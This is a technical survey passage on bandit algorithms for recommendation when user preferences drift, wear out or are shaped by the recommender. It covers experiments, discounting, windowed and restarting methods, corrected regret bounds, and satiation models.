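The algorithm may never detect a change in the opposite direction. Suppose a person ignores an arm 100 times and then comes to like it. The arm's estimated reward is 0, and its LinUCB score with $\alpha = 1$ is 0.10. If another arm's estimate stays near 0.5, LinUCB never shows the first arm again.

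### Four ways for the assumption to fail

A reader who clicked on football stories every day might stop because of drift, a change that would have happened whatever the page had shown. For instance, the reader might have lost interest in football after having a baby. Drift can affect some arms and not others. *Learning Contextual Bandits in a Non-stationary Environment* (2018) gives the example of a user whose taste in sports news changes while their taste in political news stays the same.

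The reader may instead have had enough football for now, which is called satiation. In *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) give the example of a restaurant that someone enjoys the first time but less as the recommendation is repeated. They note that repetition can also increase enjoyment.

A third possibility is preference influence, where months of political stories on the page have made the reader interested in politics. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) points out that contextual-bandit recommenders model a person's preferences as a fixed vector, even though recommendations can change those preferences.

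Finally, the reader may never have liked football much and only been trying it out. Chan and colleagues describe someone experimenting with ways to arrange a desk. A robot that takes each arrangement as a sign of what the person likes will infer the wrong preferences.

All four explanations fit the same log, a run of clicks followed by none, but they call for different responses. After drift, the algorithm should give the old clicks less weight, while after satiation it should keep their weight and stop recommending football for a while.

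*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes learning about one's preferences from changing them. If a person is only finding out what they like, their preferences stay fixed, and a system can aim for what they would choose with more information. But someone may also practise an art form in order to appreciate it, or want less because they have come to expect less from their circumstances. In these cases the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones, and more data can't show which ones a system should serve. Serving whatever the person wants now risks shifting their preferences in undesirable ways, while combining past, present and future preferences requires deciding how much each should count. The usual formula for regret can't be used to answer this question because it contains only one function $\mu$.

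### The comics experiment

Liu and colleagues tested the assumption on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each participant read 50 comics in less than half an hour and rated each from 1 to 9. The comics came from five series, which were the arms: a family strip, an office strip, single-panel gags, a conservative's political cartoons, and a liberal's political cartoons. Of the 360 people who finished, 316 passed the attention checks.

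The main test compared two groups who read the same ten comics from each series. The 40 people in the cyclic group saw one comic from each series in turn, ten times over. The 38 in the blocked group saw all ten from one series before moving to the next. If each series had a fixed expected rating, the order should make no difference on average.

Liu and colleagues used permutation tests to judge the differences. They shuffled the participants between the two groups 10,000 times, and the p-value is the share of shuffles that produced a difference at least as large as the real one. The table shows the average rating in the cyclic order minus the average in the blocked order. Heavy readers are those who read comics every day.

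| Series | Everyone | p-value for everyone | Heavy readers | Light readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 0.290 | 0.025 | −0.394 | 0.784 |
| Gag | 0.132 | 0.275 | −0.556 | 0.635 |
| Political, conservative | 0.445 | 0.004 | −0.694 | 1.274 |
| Office | 0.047 | 0.694 | −0.647 | 0.552 |
| Political, liberal | 0.573 | < 0.001 | −0.664 | 1.475 |

Three of the five series differed significantly after a correction for five tests that limited the chance of any false positive to 10 per cent. At the more common limit of 5 per cent, the family series would not have differed significantly. Heavy readers rated every series higher in blocks, while light readers rated every series higher in the cyclic order.

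The evidence is probably weaker than the p-values suggest. Liu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals by resampling individual ratings, so ten ratings from one generous reader count as ten independent observations. The permutation tests, as described, shuffle people rather than ratings and should avoid this problem, yet their p-values are almost exactly what the narrow intervals from resampling would imply. Over all 50 comics, the average total was 316.5 points in the cyclic group (reported 95 per cent interval 216 to 417) and 301.6 in the blocked group (201 to 427). These intervals are wide enough that a few more generous raters in one group could explain the gap.

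The same concern applies to the split by reading habit, which compares 17 heavy readers who saw one order with 16 who saw the other, and 23 light readers with 22. If one group simply rated more generously, its ratings would be higher for all five series, as happened in both comparisons. But among light readers the gap between the two orders widened during the session, which a constant difference in generosity would not cause. The evidence for a real change in preferences is therefore stronger for light readers.

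In the other groups, either the readers chose the series themselves or a bandit algorithm chose for them. Everyone was later asked whether the comics had captured their preferences well.

| What chose the series | People | Average total rating | Said it captured their preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore-then-commit | 39 | 324.5 | 77% |
| UCB | 40 | 323.7 | 75% |
| The reader | 74 | 319.4 | 81% |
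| Fixed cyclic order | 40 | 316.5 | 78% |
| Thompson sampling | 44 | 312.4 | 73% |
| Epsilon-greedy | 41 | 307.6 | 80% |
| Fixed blocked order | 38 | 301.6 | 63% |

Liu and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory. Epsilon-greedy had the second-lowest ratings but the second-highest later satisfaction, so a higher total reward didn't reliably mean people felt better served. Explore-then-commit had the highest ratings, even though it tries the series in turn and then shows only the one with the highest average. Repetition may therefore do little harm when people like the series. But the differences are small. UCB beat the fixed cycle by 0.14 points per comic, and in a group of 40, one person's answer changes the satisfaction figure by 2.5 percentage points.

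The algorithms used no context, so the experiment tests a stronger assumption than the one contextual bandits make. If the order of the comics affected their appeal, a context that recorded the last few series shown might have accounted for the effect. The cause is also unknown. Tiredness would lower the ratings of some series more than others, because in the blocked order one series filled the first ten places and another the last ten. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that reading 50 comics in one sitting is unusual and could cause boredom. They also chose comics partly because most people have no strong preferences about them, so tastes in music, for instance, might have been steadier.

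### Asking the same question again

A more direct test is to ask people the same question on different days. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) did this by asking which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The descriptions listed eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six scenarios appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features reordered so that people wouldn't recognise them. Of 1,410 participants, 404 passed all the attention checks and completed at least three sessions, which were up to three days apart.

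People departed from their own usual answer between 6 and 20 per cent of the time on average, depending on the scenario, and more often when some features favoured one patient and some the other. Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session and checked how often the models from different sessions agreed. Agreement declined with the time between sessions, though only weakly (correlation −0.12).

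They then divided the participants at the median of each measure. This left 147 people whose answers and models were both relatively stable and 153 for whom both were unstable. A neural network based on the Bradley-Terry model, trained on each person's own answers, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. The gap was only 5 points for a GPT-2 language model fine-tuned on everyone's answers together, but that model made more errors for every group.

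Part of these gaps would exist even if nobody's preferences changed. If someone gives an untypical answer at random 20 per cent of the time, no model can predict more than 80 per cent of their answers. The growth in errors over time is better evidence of change. Keswani and colleagues trained the network on one session and tested it on later ones. For the unstable group, the error rate rose significantly with the number of questions since training in three of four tests. The increase was smaller for the other participants. These models learned from stored answers, whereas a bandit keeps learning. However, a bandit that gives old and new answers equal weight would also lag behind changes in preferences.

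The study couldn't establish why people changed. The participants with steady answers tended to base their choices on fewer features in later sessions, perhaps because they had worked out what mattered to them or because they were tired. A system should follow the first kind of change and ignore the second, but the choices alone aren't enough to distinguish them. The participants were members of the public making hypothetical decisions, and doctors' answers might be steadier.

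Preferences between AI replies are no more consistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of replies again after three days and preferred the same one in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74 per cent for strong preferences and 59 per cent for slight ones. Preferences may have changed within the three days, but fixed preferences with noisy choices could produce the same result. Someone who always has an 80 per cent chance of preferring one reply will agree with themselves in $0.8^2 + 0.2^2$, or 68 per cent, of repeated comparisons. To separate noise from change, a study needs repeats at different intervals, because drift, unlike noise, lowers agreement as the interval grows.

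Some answers may not reflect any preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges, each pair scored by the same person, from PRISM, a dataset of ratings of AI replies. In 19.9 per cent of the pairs, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They also examined 44 cases in which the conflicting scores were for exactly the same text. They judged that in 25 the person had no real preference, in 14 the person had formed one on the spot from whatever seemed important, and in only one the person had a genuine but unsettled view. Because these 44 cases were picked for their inconsistency, the proportions don't show how often people lack a preference in general.

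### Whether the assumption is good enough over short spans

A common defence of this assumption is that preferences change too slowly to matter while an algorithm is learning. Tan and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume fixed preferences when a system deals with people only over short periods and their wider social context can be ignored. *Bandits for Efficient Experimentation* (2026) describes average engagement with a content category, such as sports or politics, as "stable over weeks". A news story may be available for less time than that; in the Yahoo data that Min and Russo examined, an article stayed in the pool for 17.9 hours on average.

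The assumption that preferences stay fixed is defensible when they drift slowly. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models an assistant that closes a fixed fraction $\lambda$ of the gap between its estimate and the user's values at every step. If the values move at a steady speed $v$, the gap settles at $v/\lambda$. LinUCB instead weights all rounds equally, so each new round moves its estimates less and the gap keeps growing. With one constant feature and an expected reward that rises by 0.0005 per showing, the estimate lags by about 0.025 after 100 showings and by 0.25 after 1,000, ignoring the ridge penalty. Over a short run, the lag is small compared with the noise in the clicks.

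However, a change over a short time isn't necessarily small. If the effect in the comics experiment is real, it appeared within half an hour. It was modest for readers as a whole, at most 0.573 points on a scale whose ends are eight points apart, but it reached almost 1.5 points for light readers. Such a change matters for a bandit only if it alters which arm is best, and Liu and colleagues didn't test whether it did.

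An average can also stay stable while people change in opposite ways. For the office strip, the order of the comics made a difference of only 0.047 overall, but −0.647 for heavy readers and 0.552 for light ones. Someone who checked only the average would conclude that the order didn't matter, which might be good enough for choosing one strip for everyone but not for personalisation.

Ghafouri and colleagues found evidence against another version of the defence, which is that inconsistencies average out over many judgements. They used PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated how harmful various prompts were. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the rest, on a 100-point scale. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 per cent of the prompts. More ratings from the same mix of people would not remove the difference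 between the two halves.

Whether a span is short depends on how quickly the algorithm collects data. Min and Russo proved that a form of Thompson sampling that allows for change has an average regret per round of at most about $\sigma\sqrt{K/\tau}$, ignoring logarithms, where $K$ is the number of arms, $\sigma$ measures the noise and $\tau$ is the average number of rounds before the best arm changes. With four arms and $\sigma = 1/2$, the bound is about 0.001 clicks per visit for a busy site that gets a million visits before its best arm changes. For one person who reads ten stories a day and whose favourite topic changes every month, $\tau$ is 300 and the bound is about 0.06, close to the click rate of a good story.

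The assumption that preferences stay fixed is therefore much safer for the general appeal of a news story than for one reader's tastes. The worst-case regret bounds take months to become informative for a single reader, while Keswani and colleagues found signs of change in preferences within two weeks. A system that starts from other people's tastes can learn a new user's much faster, so the user's tastes have less time to change while it learns. But if it keeps giving those early answers full weight for years, it relies on the assumption just as heavily.

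## Algorithms for preferences that drift or wear out

An algorithm can follow drifting preferences by forgetting old responses, either gradually or all at once. Algorithms for satiation instead keep the old data and model how enjoyment falls and recovers.

### Discounting old responses

Russac, Vernade and Cappé (2019), in *Weighted Linear Bandits for Non-Stationary Environments*, introduced D-LinUCB, a version of LinUCB that multiplies the weight of every past round by a discount $\gamma$ each time a new round arrives. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a click counts for 0.60 after ten rounds and for less than 0.01 after ninety. All arms share one set of weights, and $x$ describes the person and the chosen arm together. After each round, the algorithm updates its ridge regression as follows:

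$$A \leftarrow \gamma A + xx^\top + (1-\gamma)I,\qquad b \leftarrow \gamma b + r\,x,\qquad \hat\theta = A^{-1}b.$$

The term $(1-\gamma)I$ tops up the ridge penalty, which would otherwise fade along with the data. Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives the ordinary LinUCB update. The width needs a second matrix, because a click with weight $w$ adds noise in proportion to $w^2$:

$$\tilde A \leftarrow \gamma^2 \tilde A + xx^\top + (1-\gamma^2)I,\qquad w(x)=\sqrt{x^\top A^{-1}\tilde A A^{-1}x}.$$

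Take again the arm that someone liked 100 times and then never again. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the 100 likes have a combined weight of 19.88 when the change comes, and after $m$ rewards of zero the estimate is

$$\hat\theta=\frac{19.88\times 0.95^m}{1+20\,(1-0.95^{100+m})}.$$

The discounted estimate is 0.513 after 12 zeros and 0.487 after 13, whereas the undiscounted estimate takes 100 zeros to fall below 0.5. A longer history barely slows the discounted estimate's fall, because the oldest likes already carry little weight.

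| Discount | Zeros needed after 100 likes | Zeros needed after 1,000 likes | Typical error if nothing changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 100 | 1,000 | shrinks towards 0 |
| 0.99 | 48 | 68 | 0.035 |
| 0.95 | 13 | 13 | 0.080 |
| 0.90 | 6 | 6 | 0.115 |

The last column shows how noisy forgetting makes the estimate for an arm that the person likes half the time. If we ignore the ridge penalty, a discounted average is as noisy as a plain average of $(1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$ rounds. For $\gamma = 0.95$ that is 39 rounds, whether the algorithm has run for a week or ten years. By contrast, an undiscounted average of 10,000 rounds has a typical error of 0.005. On a news page, an algorithm with this discount could not reliably distinguish a story with a click rate of 0.08 from one with a rate of 0.06, because the typical error for the better story alone is 0.043.

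Discounting also makes the algorithm return to arms it has abandoned, such as the one that a person ignored 100 times and LinUCB never showed again. D-LinUCB gradually discounts the evidence against that arm, so the arm's width grows. With $\alpha = 1$ and another arm that the person likes half the time, the algorithm tries the ignored arm again after about 70 rounds. If the person still dislikes it, the algorithm keeps trying it about once every 17 rounds, assuming the other arm's estimate stays at its average. The algorithm therefore loses about 0.03 likes per round for as long as it runs.

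The same weights work with Thompson sampling. Kim and Tewari (2019), in *Randomized Exploration for Non-Stationary Stochastic Linear Bandits*, proposed a version that draws its random preference model from discounted data.

### Windows, restarts and change detection

A sliding window gives full weight to the last $w$ rounds and none to earlier ones. *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, 2018) applied it to linear bandits. With a window of 25 rounds, the estimate for the arm in the example also falls below 0.5 after 13 zeros. It reaches 0 after 25, when the discounted estimate is still 0.26. But the windowed estimate is noisier, with a typical error of 0.10 instead of 0.08, and the algorithm has to store every round in the window so that it can remove each one later.

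A simpler method, from *A Simple Approach for Non-stationary Linear Bandits* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), is to restart an ordinary linear UCB algorithm every $H$ rounds, erasing everything it has learned. The algorithm stores only its running totals. How fast it reacts depends on when the change comes between restarts. With a restart every 50 rounds, the estimate in the example falls below 0.5 after at most 25 zeros, and after about 12 on average. But each restart also erases what was still true, so the algorithm has to test every arm again.

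These methods forget old data on a schedule, even when preferences are stable. Change-detection methods are designed to forget it only when preferences have changed. One such algorithm, dLinUCB, keeps several LinUCB models and counts how often recent rewards fall far from each model's predictions. It deletes models that miss too often and starts a new one when no remaining model predicts well.

Russac and colleagues compared the approaches in simulations with two features and 6,000 rounds. In one, the true weights jumped three times, from $(1,0)$ to $(-1,0)$, then to $(0,1)$ and then to $(0,-1)$. dLinUCB detected the first jump in 95 of 100 runs, the second in none and the third in 6. It did better with less noise. D-LinUCB and the sliding window followed each jump after a delay. In another simulation, the weights turned slowly from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$ over 3,000 rounds. Each step was too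 small for dLinUCB to detect, so it did no better than LinUCB, while D-LinUCB and the sliding window tracked the turn.

A third simulation used advertising data from the company Criteo, with 50 features, and reversed the sign of 60 per cent of the weights after 4,000 rounds. LinUCB did better than the methods that forget until the reversal, but those methods recovered much faster afterwards. Their weaker performance before the reversal is consistent with the table above, but not every kind of adaptive system may have this disadvantage. *Learning User Preferences in Non-Stationary Environments* (2021) found that an algorithm designed for changing tastes beat static ones even when tastes stayed the same, though its advantage may have come from how it pools data across users through collaborative filtering.

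In *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?*, Vaquet and Hinder (2026) tested drift detectors on synthetic data streams, without a bandit choosing what to observe. Detection helped when drift was severe. When drift was mild, false alarms and too many updates could make predictions worse, and continuous adaptation without a detector could work equally well. Detection is harder for a bandit because it can't detect a change in an arm it isn't showing.

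### Dynamic regret and the variation budget

If preferences change, the benchmark has to change with them. *Dynamic regret* compares each choice with the arm that is best at that moment. For linear rewards with true weights $\theta_t$ in round $t$, it is

$$R_{\mathrm{dyn}}(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\max_a x_{t,a}^\top\theta_t - x_{t,a_t}^\top\theta_t\Big).$$

No algorithm can keep this low if the weights change completely in every round, so the guarantees depend on how much they move. The *variation budget* $B_T$ is an upper limit on the total distance that the weights travel:

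$$\sum_{t=2}^{T}\lVert\theta_t-\theta_{t-1}\rVert_2\le B_T.$$

The three jumps in Russac and colleagues' simulation add up to a budget of 5.41, and the slow quarter-turn to 1.57. A single jump between the end points of the quarter-turn would use 1.41, nearly as much as the slow turn. The budget therefore measures how far tastes move but barely distinguishes sudden changes from gradual ones.

Cheung and colleagues proved that in the worst case no algorithm can keep dynamic regret below the order of

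$$d^{2/3}B_T^{1/3}T^{2/3},$$

where $d$ is the number of features. If a person's tastes keep moving at a steady pace, $B_T$ grows in proportion to $T$ and so does this bound. The average loss per round then never shrinks to zero, however good the algorithm is.

### The error in the early proofs

Cheung and colleagues also claimed that their windowed algorithm achieved this rate, apart from logarithmic factors, and Russac and colleagues claimed the same for discounting. Zhao and colleagues then found an error that undermined both proofs, as well as Kim and Tewari's proof and an early version of their own.

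The early proofs assumed that old data can't push the estimate further from the truth than the weights have moved. This is correct for a single average. If an arm's expected reward falls from 0.8 to 0.2, a mixture of old and new rewards averages between those two values. But the assumption can fail with several features.

Suppose a reader's weights are $(1,0)$ and all the old data come from the context $(1,0)$, where the expected reward is 1. The reader then loses interest in everything, so the weights become $(0,0)$, and all the new data come from the context $(0.8,0.6)$, where the expected reward is 0. Without noise or a ridge penalty, regression fits both sets of data exactly. The first weight must be 1, and the second must satisfy $0.8 + 0.6\,\hat\theta_2 = 0$, which gives $-1.33$. The true weights moved by a distance of 1, but the estimate is 1.67 away from their new value.

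The early proofs made an algebraic error about the matrix that turns a past change in the weights into an error in the estimate. They treated this matrix as symmetric because it has the same eigenvalues as a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues. Zhao and colleagues give the counterexample of a matrix $Q$ with rows $(1,-10)$ and $(0,1)$, which has the same eigenvalues as the identity matrix, but for $z=(1,1)$ the product $z^\top Qz$ is $-8$ instead of 2. They also constructed a case in which the matrix magnifies a past change by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of rounds since the last restart, so a more careful proof could not have fixed this step.

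Their repair leaves the algorithms alone and includes the magnification in the bound. For restarts every $H$ rounds, dynamic regret is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt d\,H^{3/2}B_T+\frac{dT}{\sqrt H}.$$

The first term is the cost of using outdated responses, and the second is the cost of relearning after each restart. The best compromise is $H=d^{1/4}\sqrt{T/B_T}$, which gives

$$d^{7/8}B_T^{1/4}T^{3/4}.$$

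The same rate holds for windows and discounting. With six features, a budget of 1 and a million rounds, the originally claimed bound is about 33,000 and the corrected bound is about 152,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. *Efficient Learning in Non-Stationary Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2020) separately corrected the proof for windows and reached the same rate.

Nobody has shown that these algorithms do worse than originally claimed. Zhao and colleagues say they are unsure whether the gap comes from their analysis or from the algorithms. *Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Non-stationary Linear Bandits* (2024) still describes the corrected rate as the state of the art for windows and restarts, and its bound matches that rate when rewards are as noisy as possible. *Revisiting Weighted Strategy for Non-stationary Parametric Bandits and MDPs* (2026) simplified the discounted algorithm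 and its proof without improving the rate. The $T^{2/3}$ rate still holds for bandits that keep a separate average for each arm.

### When the amount of change is unknown

The formula for $H$ contains $B_T$, which a designer can't know in advance. For a reader who sees ten stories a day for a year, with six features, the formula gives a restart every 95 stories if $B_T$ is 1 and every 47 if it is 4.

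Cheung and colleagues' solution, *bandit-over-bandit*, uses a second bandit algorithm to choose the setting. Zhao and colleagues adapted it to restarts:

1. Divide the run into episodes of about $d\sqrt T$ rounds.
2. List possible restart periods, each about twice the one before.
3. At the start of each episode, let the second algorithm pick a period from the list.
4. Run the restarting algorithm for the episode, and give its total reward to the second algorithm as feedback.

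The second algorithm is Exp3, which does not assume that rewards follow a fixed distribution. The combination has the same $T^{3/4}$ guarantee even when $B_T$ is unknown. On a site with a million visits and six features, the combination has 167 episodes to compare 11 restart periods. For the single reader, a year of 3,650 stories gives about ten episodes to compare seven periods, so it can try each period little more than once. A designer who serves individuals would probably do better to choose a period using other people's data.

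*Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (2021) introduces MASTER, a method that wraps around any existing UCB-based algorithm and checks for signs that the environment has changed. MASTER achieves the optimal rate of dynamic regret without requiring the amount of change as an input.

MASTER's guarantee is of little use for runs of realistic length. Gerogiannis (2024) proved in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* that MASTER's detector never triggers within a practical number of rounds, so the method behaves much like one that restarts at random. Its regret bound also exceeds the largest possible regret unless the run is unreasonably long. In simulations of bandits whose rewards changed abruptly, methods that restarted when a statistical test detected a change consistently did better than MASTER. Abrupt changes suit detectors, however,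 and a detector can miss gradual drift, as Russac and colleagues' slow turn shows.

### Comparisons under drift

Discounting carries over easily to comparisons. A dueling bandit can give each past comparison the weight $\gamma^{t-\tau}$ when it fits the Bradley-Terry model, so that the estimated weights solve

$$\sum_{\tau<t}\gamma^{\,t-\tau}\big(o_\tau-\sigma(z_\tau^\top\hat\theta)\big)z_\tau=0.$$

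Suppose a user prefers replies with tables in eight comparisons and then prefers replies without them in the next eight. A fit that counts all sixteen comparisons equally gives tables a weight of 0. If each comparison's influence is instead multiplied by $\gamma=0.9$ every time a new one arrives, the weight is $8\ln 0.9$, or $-0.84$, which predicts that the user will choose the reply with a table 30 per cent of the time.

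If a user becomes harder to please in general, an algorithm that learns from comparisons has nothing to relearn, because the utilities of both replies fall by the same amount and their difference stays the same. But discounting older comparisons limits how precise the estimate can be. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it is never more precise than an estimate from 19 equally weighted comparisons. That is enough to compare two replies of similar quality, but about 600 are needed when their utilities differ by 5, so an algorithm that discounts this fast can't measure large differences.

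The guarantees for dueling bandits described earlier all assume fixed utilities. In *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences*, Agarwal and Brown (2024) make the same point about the dueling-bandit work they review, and study a related problem in which preferences change. In each round, the recommender shows a menu of $k$ items and the person picks one, with probability proportional to its current score. The scores depend on a record of the person's past picks, with older picks discounted. If the discount factor is 0.9 and someone who has always read politics picks two sports stories in a row, sport makes up 10 per cent of the record after the first pick and 19 per cent after the second.

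How well an algorithm can do depends on the length of this memory. Agarwal and Brown measure regret against the mixes of items that the recommender could bring about regardless of what the person remembers. If the memory lengthens with the run, an efficient algorithm can keep this regret growing more slowly than $T$, as long as the scores change smoothly with the record. If the memory stays short, then for some smooth preferences no efficient algorithm can compete with those mixes, even when the recommender's reward for each item never changes. The menus in this model affect what the person picks and therefore their later tastes, so the model covers the recommender's influence as well as drift.

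### Satiation and recovery

Liu and colleagues sort the models of satiation by what the reward depends on:

| Model | Expected reward depends on | Does it recover? |
|---|---|---|
| Rotting bandit | how many times the algorithm has shown the arm | no |
| Recharging bandit | how long ago it last showed the arm | yes, with rest |
| Rebounding bandit | a satiation level that builds up and fades | yes, with rest |

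A rotting bandit suits a joke or a puzzle that permanently loses its appeal with repetition. If the reward curves are known, the best plan is always to show the arm with the highest current reward. Saving an arm for later has no benefit, because its reward changes only when the algorithm shows it and never recovers.

Choosing the option with the highest current reward can fail in a recharging bandit, which Kleinberg and Immorlica introduced in 2018. Suppose a comedy podcast brings no reward if the app recommends it twice in a row, 0.5 after one round of rest and 0.9 after two or more. A news podcast always brings 0.45. An app that picks the higher current reward returns to the comedy after one round of rest, because 0.5 is more than 0.45, and averages 0.475 per round. Playing the news twice before each comedy episode averages (0.9 + 0.45 + 0.45)/3, or 0.6. A contextual bandit would still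 choose the worse schedule even if its context included the time since the last comedy episode, because it maximises the reward of one round at a time.

*Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (2020) uses a linear dynamic system, in which the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the latest action. A simple version without noise gives each arm a satiation level $s_t$, which starts at 0 and changes according to

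$$s_{t+1}=\rho\,(s_t+u_t),$$

where $u_t$ is 1 if the algorithm shows the arm in round $t$ and 0 otherwise, and $\rho$ is the fraction of satiation that remains after a round. The expected reward is $c-\kappa s_t$, where $c$ is the arm's appeal when fresh and $\kappa$ is the person's sensitivity to repetition.

Let $\rho=0.5$ and $\kappa=0.4$ for two podcasts, a comedy with $c=0.8$ and a history series with $c=0.7$. The comedy is better when both are fresh and when both are equally stale, but alternating them earns more than repeating it:

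| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy every time | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 3.19 |
| Comedy, then history, in turn | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 4.05 |

When the app repeats the comedy, the comedy's satiation rises from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 and approaches 1, so each repeat adds less satiation than the one before. When the app alternates, each podcast has a round to recover. In the long run, the app earns 0.40 per round by repeating and 0.62 by alternating.

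The comedy's average reward is 0.53 in the first row and 0.73 in the second, although the listener is the same. If an algorithm keeps one average per podcast, that average therefore depends partly on when the algorithm recommends the podcast. Discounting doesn't solve this, because a discounting algorithm treats the falling rewards in the first row as drift. It lowers its estimate of the comedy and switches to the history series, then gives less and less weight to the rewards from when the comedy was fresh.

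Learning a rebounding model takes more data than learning an average. The algorithm has to estimate $c$, $\kappa$ and $\rho$ for each arm without observing the satiation level, and it can learn how fast an arm recovers only by withholding it for a while and then showing it again. A model in which repetition always lowers enjoyment also won't suit everyone, because heavy readers in the comics experiment gave higher ratings when each series came in one block.

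Rotation can have drawbacks that these models omit. In a 2018 study cited in *Block Optimism for Nonstationary Bandits with Latent Linear Dynamics* (2026), Kovacs, Wu and Bernstein rotated the methods that a program used to help people change their online behaviour. Rotation made the program more effective but also made more people abandon it. If the reward counts only those who stay, it will reflect the gain in effectiveness but not the increase in dropouts.

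### Recent measurements

Tests in 2026 mostly used simulated changes or stored histories, so researchers could tell when preferences changed but not how people would have reacted to a different choice. The results suggest that the benefit of adapting varies widely between users.

*PEARL* (2026) tests a method that forgets and explores more when its prediction errors rise. The researchers reversed part of each simulated user's preferences and compared the method with a greedy one. Its advantage was 3.9 percentage points for the third of users who had been most predictable before the change, 1.9 for the middle third and negligible for the least predictable third. An error-based method needs accurate predictions to begin with, because otherwise a change in preferences hardly alters the size of its errors. A version that stopped learning after training failed for all three groups.

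In *PREFER* (2026), a system chose which points from product reviews to include in a summary for each user. The simulated user's interest moved steadily from one aspect of the product to another. Two versions of the system lagged behind this shift, but the one that selected points with some randomness recovered better. The other version probably did worse because it kept selecting points about the old interest and so collected little evidence about the new one.

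Results on real user histories are mixed for recommenders that are not bandits. *Preference-Drift-Aware Subsequence Learning and Hierarchical Context Fusion for Long-Sequence Generative Recommendation* (2026) splits a user's history where tastes seem to change, then combines recent behaviour with long-term preferences. On KuaiRec, a dataset of short-video viewing, splitting raised the share of relevant items found in the top 20 by 21.6 per cent compared with the same model without it. The gains on shopping data from Taobao were moderate.

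*MEMOIR* (2026) grouped Amazon users by how much their purchases and ratings shifted over time. Its model, which keeps a memory of past behaviour, ranked items better than competing models for the users with the most drift and those with the least. For the half of users in between, an existing model did better on every measure. The researchers suggest that their model assumes tastes move in a consistent direction, while these users' tastes may go back and forth, but they haven't tested this explanation.

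An average over a whole history can also hide how well an algorithm adapts. *A Benchmark Suite for Online Learning of Non-Stationary User Preferences* (Bunescu, December 2026) measures adaptation separately. Its synthetic part contains many user profiles whose interests shift, broaden or stay the same. Its real part uses a large book-recommendation dataset, in which heuristics mark when a reader's preferences were stable or changed substantially. The benchmark scores eight online learning algorithms on how well they predict ratings, estimate preferences and detect changes.

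Algorithms that predicted ratings well did not necessarily track preferences well. Bunescu points out that preferences change infrequently, so most of the ratings in an average come from stable periods. Suppose a reader's tastes change once in 1,000 rounds. One algorithm has an average error of 0.20 in stable periods but takes 100 rounds to adjust, with an error of 0.60 during that time. Another has an error of 0.25 in stable periods and adjusts in ten rounds, also with an error of 0.60 while adjusting. The first algorithm has the lower overall error, 0.240 compared with 0.254, even though it takes ten times as long to adjust.

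In the real-data part of the benchmark, the rules infer changes in taste from what people read and rated, so a reader who turns to crime novels for one holiday may look like someone whose preferences have changed. In the synthetic part, the true preferences are known, and the benchmark varies whether the items shown match those preferences or an algorithm's estimate of them.

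## When the algorithm's choices change what people prefer

Algorithms for drift assume that a person's tastes change independently of what the page shows. *Preference influence* is a change in tastes that the algorithm causes, and it creates a feedback loop. Suppose a news page's algorithm estimates that a reader slightly prefers sport to politics, so it shows more sport. The reader gets to know the players, starts following a team and clicks on sport more often. The estimate rises, and the algorithm shows still more sport. The log shows that the reader likes sport, but not that the page helped cause this preference.

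A greedy algorithm can also get stuck on sport when the reader's tastes stay fixed, but more exploration can correct that mistake. If the reader's tastes have changed, exploration has no fixed preference to recover.

An algorithm can also change which people use a site. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a site whose inflammatory stories attract people with extreme views and drive moderate readers away. The algorithm's results may seem to improve even if nobody's tastes have changed.

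### A model of the loop

*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, a thesis by Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, models a linear bandit that assumes the user's tastes are fixed, although they move towards whatever it shows. Each item $k$ has a list of features $w_k$, and the user's taste in round $t$ is a list of the same length, $\psi_t$. Each round has four steps.

1. The algorithm shows item $k$ with probability
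$$\pi_k(\theta_t)=\frac{e^{a\,w_k^\top\theta_t}}{\sum_j e^{a\,w_j^\top\theta_t}},$$
where $\theta_t$ is its estimate of the user's taste.
2. The user responds to the chosen item $A_t$ with the reward $R_t = w_{A_t}^\top\psi_t$ plus noise.
3. The algorithm fits $\theta_{t+1}$ to all the rewards so far by ridge regression, giving old and new rewards equal weight.
4. The user's taste moves a fraction $\beta_t$ of the way towards the item:
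$$\psi_{t+1}=\psi_t+\beta_t\,(w_{A_t}-\psi_t).$$

The number $a$ sets how strongly the algorithm exploits its estimates. At $a=0$ it shows every item equally often, and when $a$ is large it nearly always shows the item with the highest estimate. The fraction $\beta_t$ shrinks roughly as $\rho/t$, for a constant $\rho$, because early experiences tend to shape tastes most.

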